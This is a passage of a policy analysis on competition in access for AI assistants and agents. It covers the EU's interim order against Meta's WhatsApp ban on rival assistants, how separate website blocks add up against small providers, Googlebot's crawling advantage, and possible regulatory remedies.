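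According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the European Commission rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the Commissioner responsible for competition, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures.

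Meta's best argument is probably that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay", as it complained in the statement quoted by Chan. The order covers OpenAI as fully as it does Luzia. If Meta eventually wins, it will have carried its competitors' messages for up to three years without payment. The Commission answers that Meta chose those terms itself in 2024.

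### Would the same reasoning help agents on Amazon?

Meta is on the other side of a similar dispute in the United States, where Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent. The WhatsApp order would be only a weak precedent for Muse or Comet, even in Europe. A regulator would first have to show that Amazon is dominant in a relevant market. It would then have to address the fact that Meta invited AI assistants onto WhatsApp before removing them, whereas Amazon built its shop for human customers and never invited outside agents.

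US law is even less favourable to excluded assistants. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court stressed that even a monopolist can generally choose whom to deal with. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which involved a company that ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Companies whose assistants were on WhatsApp could try to use that exception, but Perplexity could not easily do so for Comet, because Amazon had refused its agents from the start.

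### Many small refusals

Most agents depend on the decisions of thousands of separate websites rather than on one platform. Suppose each website independently admits a large provider's agent 95% of the time and a small provider's 70% of the time. The table shows how often each agent can complete a task that requires access to all of several sites, such as a full price comparison.

| Sites needed | Large provider | Small provider |
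|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 4 | 81% | 24% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |

A moderate gap on each site becomes a very large one for tasks that involve many sites. These numbers are invented, and real sites don't decide independently, because many rely on the same lists of approved agents. An agent on a widely used list will get in nearly everywhere, while one missing from it could fail even at tasks that need only one site.

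Separate deals also favour large providers. If an agreement with a website costs €20,000 in staff and legal time, 100 agreements cost €2 million. Excluding any payments to the websites, that is 20 cents per user for a provider with 10 million users and €200 for one with 10,000.

Developers of open-weight models often don't operate the agents that use them, so they have no traffic of their own to sign and no network addresses to publish. If 5,000 people run such an agent on rented servers, each copy is a separate unknown visitor, and probably none has enough traffic to qualify for Cloudflare's list.

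Access depends more on who operates the agent than on which model it uses. A large company could run the same open-weight model as a small operator behind its own signed browser, and only the company would be visible to websites. Someone who runs the model in Chrome at home may also get access, because the visit looks much like a person's. The restrictions therefore most affect small operators that use data centres and identify themselves honestly. This follows from how the lists work, but no study appears to have measured how many sites small operators lose access to.

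Competition law is poorly suited to exclusion by many separate sites. The EU rule that the Commission used against Meta applies only to dominant companies, and a single publisher or shop is rarely dominant. If thousands of sites each refuse a start-up for their own reasons, together they could exclude it as effectively as Meta's ban without any of them breaking that rule. A regulator could more easily act against a dominant company that keeps a list of agents for many sites, or against sites that had agreed on whom to block.

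### The crawler that sites can't afford to block

Googlebot, Google's search crawler, has an advantage because almost no publishers block it. Those that did would lose the readers who arrive from Google's search results. Googlebot also collects the pages that Google uses for AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. The Google-Extended label covers training and does not keep pages out of those answers. A separate tag keeps a page's text out of them, but it also removes the page's preview from ordinary search results.

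A publisher can therefore block OpenAI's crawler until OpenAI pays, but it would lose readers if it blocked Google's. Even Time, which sends several AI companies' bots a separate page, sends Googlebot the ordinary one.

Cloudflare reported in January 2026 that over two months Googlebot had reached almost twice as many different pages on Cloudflare's network as OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawler. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from blocking, because Google may try to visit more pages. It also doesn't show that Google's AI products are better as a result. Some rivals also benefit from Googlebot's access, since Seiden and colleagues found their chatbots repeating facts that only Googlebot had received.

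The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, five days after it opened the WhatsApp case. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse, and whether Google gives itself privileged access to content, which would disadvantage companies with competing models. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special regulatory status in search in October 2025. In January 2026, it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving its search results.

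The British proposal would shrink Google's advantage by letting publishers withhold content from Google, but it would not give small AI companies access to more pages. In September 2025, a US court instead ordered Google to share some of its search index data with qualified competitors. Google later appealed the ruling. Sharing the data could help start-ups directly, but it would not give publishers more control over who uses their work.

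Google's browsing agent, Google-Agent, doesn't automatically share Googlebot's advantage. It has its own name, so a shop should be able to block it and still appear in the search results.

### The case for selective access

Websites also have good reasons to admit some agents and not others. A publisher that must admit everyone on equal terms can't offer a licence worth paying for, and may publish less if people read AI answers instead of visiting its site. Selective access also gives providers a reason to behave well. As the calculation about hiding showed, a provider benefits from declaring its agent's identity only if sites admit enough declared agents, and a site that admits careless agents as readily as careful ones doesn't reward providers for taking care.

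Exclusive or early agreements can also help a newcomer. A shop may be willing to redesign its checkout for one small provider if the two can share the benefits for a year, but not if every competitor can use the new checkout from the first day.

Meta's ban had few of these benefits. Until March 2026 it raised no money from the assistants it excluded, and it applied to all of them regardless of how they behaved. A publisher that admits only paying bots can cite its need for revenue, as a shop can cite fraudulent orders when it blocks the agent that placed them. The argument for selective access is much weaker when the company controlling access also sells a competing assistant and rivals have few other ways to reach the same users.

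### Remedies and what they cost

Regulators could require a platform with its own assistant to give rivals access on equal terms. Charging the same fee to all assistants would not be enough, because five cents a message would be a real cost to a rival such as Luzia but only a transfer within Meta. Regulators would have to set a fee based on the platform's costs or, as the Commission did, bring back earlier terms. Setting a fee takes a long time, and bringing back earlier terms can make the platform carry traffic for free. Either remedy could also make companies more reluctant to open a new interface if they expect never to be able to close it.

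Platforms and companies that keep lists could publish the criteria an agent must meet to get in. Meta decided at its "sole discretion", so Elcano had no criteria to meet. Publishing rules takes little effort, but fraudsters can read them too, so sites would have to keep secret some details of how they detect abuse. A minimum traffic requirement would still favour large companies. A separate route for new providers, such as a low limit on requests that rises with good behaviour, would reduce this problem.

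A refused provider could have a right to reasons and to an appeal decided within a few weeks. This would matter most to small companies, which may not survive a long investigation. EU antitrust investigations take almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, and the case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services ran from 2010 to 2024. But spammers would appeal too, and a small shop can't employ people to answer them. A duty to give reasons and hear appeals would make more sense for large platforms and for companies whose lists many sites use.

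**A right to use the agent of one's choice** would help users and small providers most, because nobody would have to prove that a website is dominant. It would also cost the most. Websites would lose some advertising revenue and might charge users to make up for it, and they would need a way to hold someone responsible for each agent's mistakes. If the law assigned that responsibility through licences, as the EU does for payment apps, the cost of a licence could exclude the small and open-weight developers the right was meant to help. A narrower right could cover only customers' own accounts, which they already have permission to enter, and let publishers charge bots for articles.
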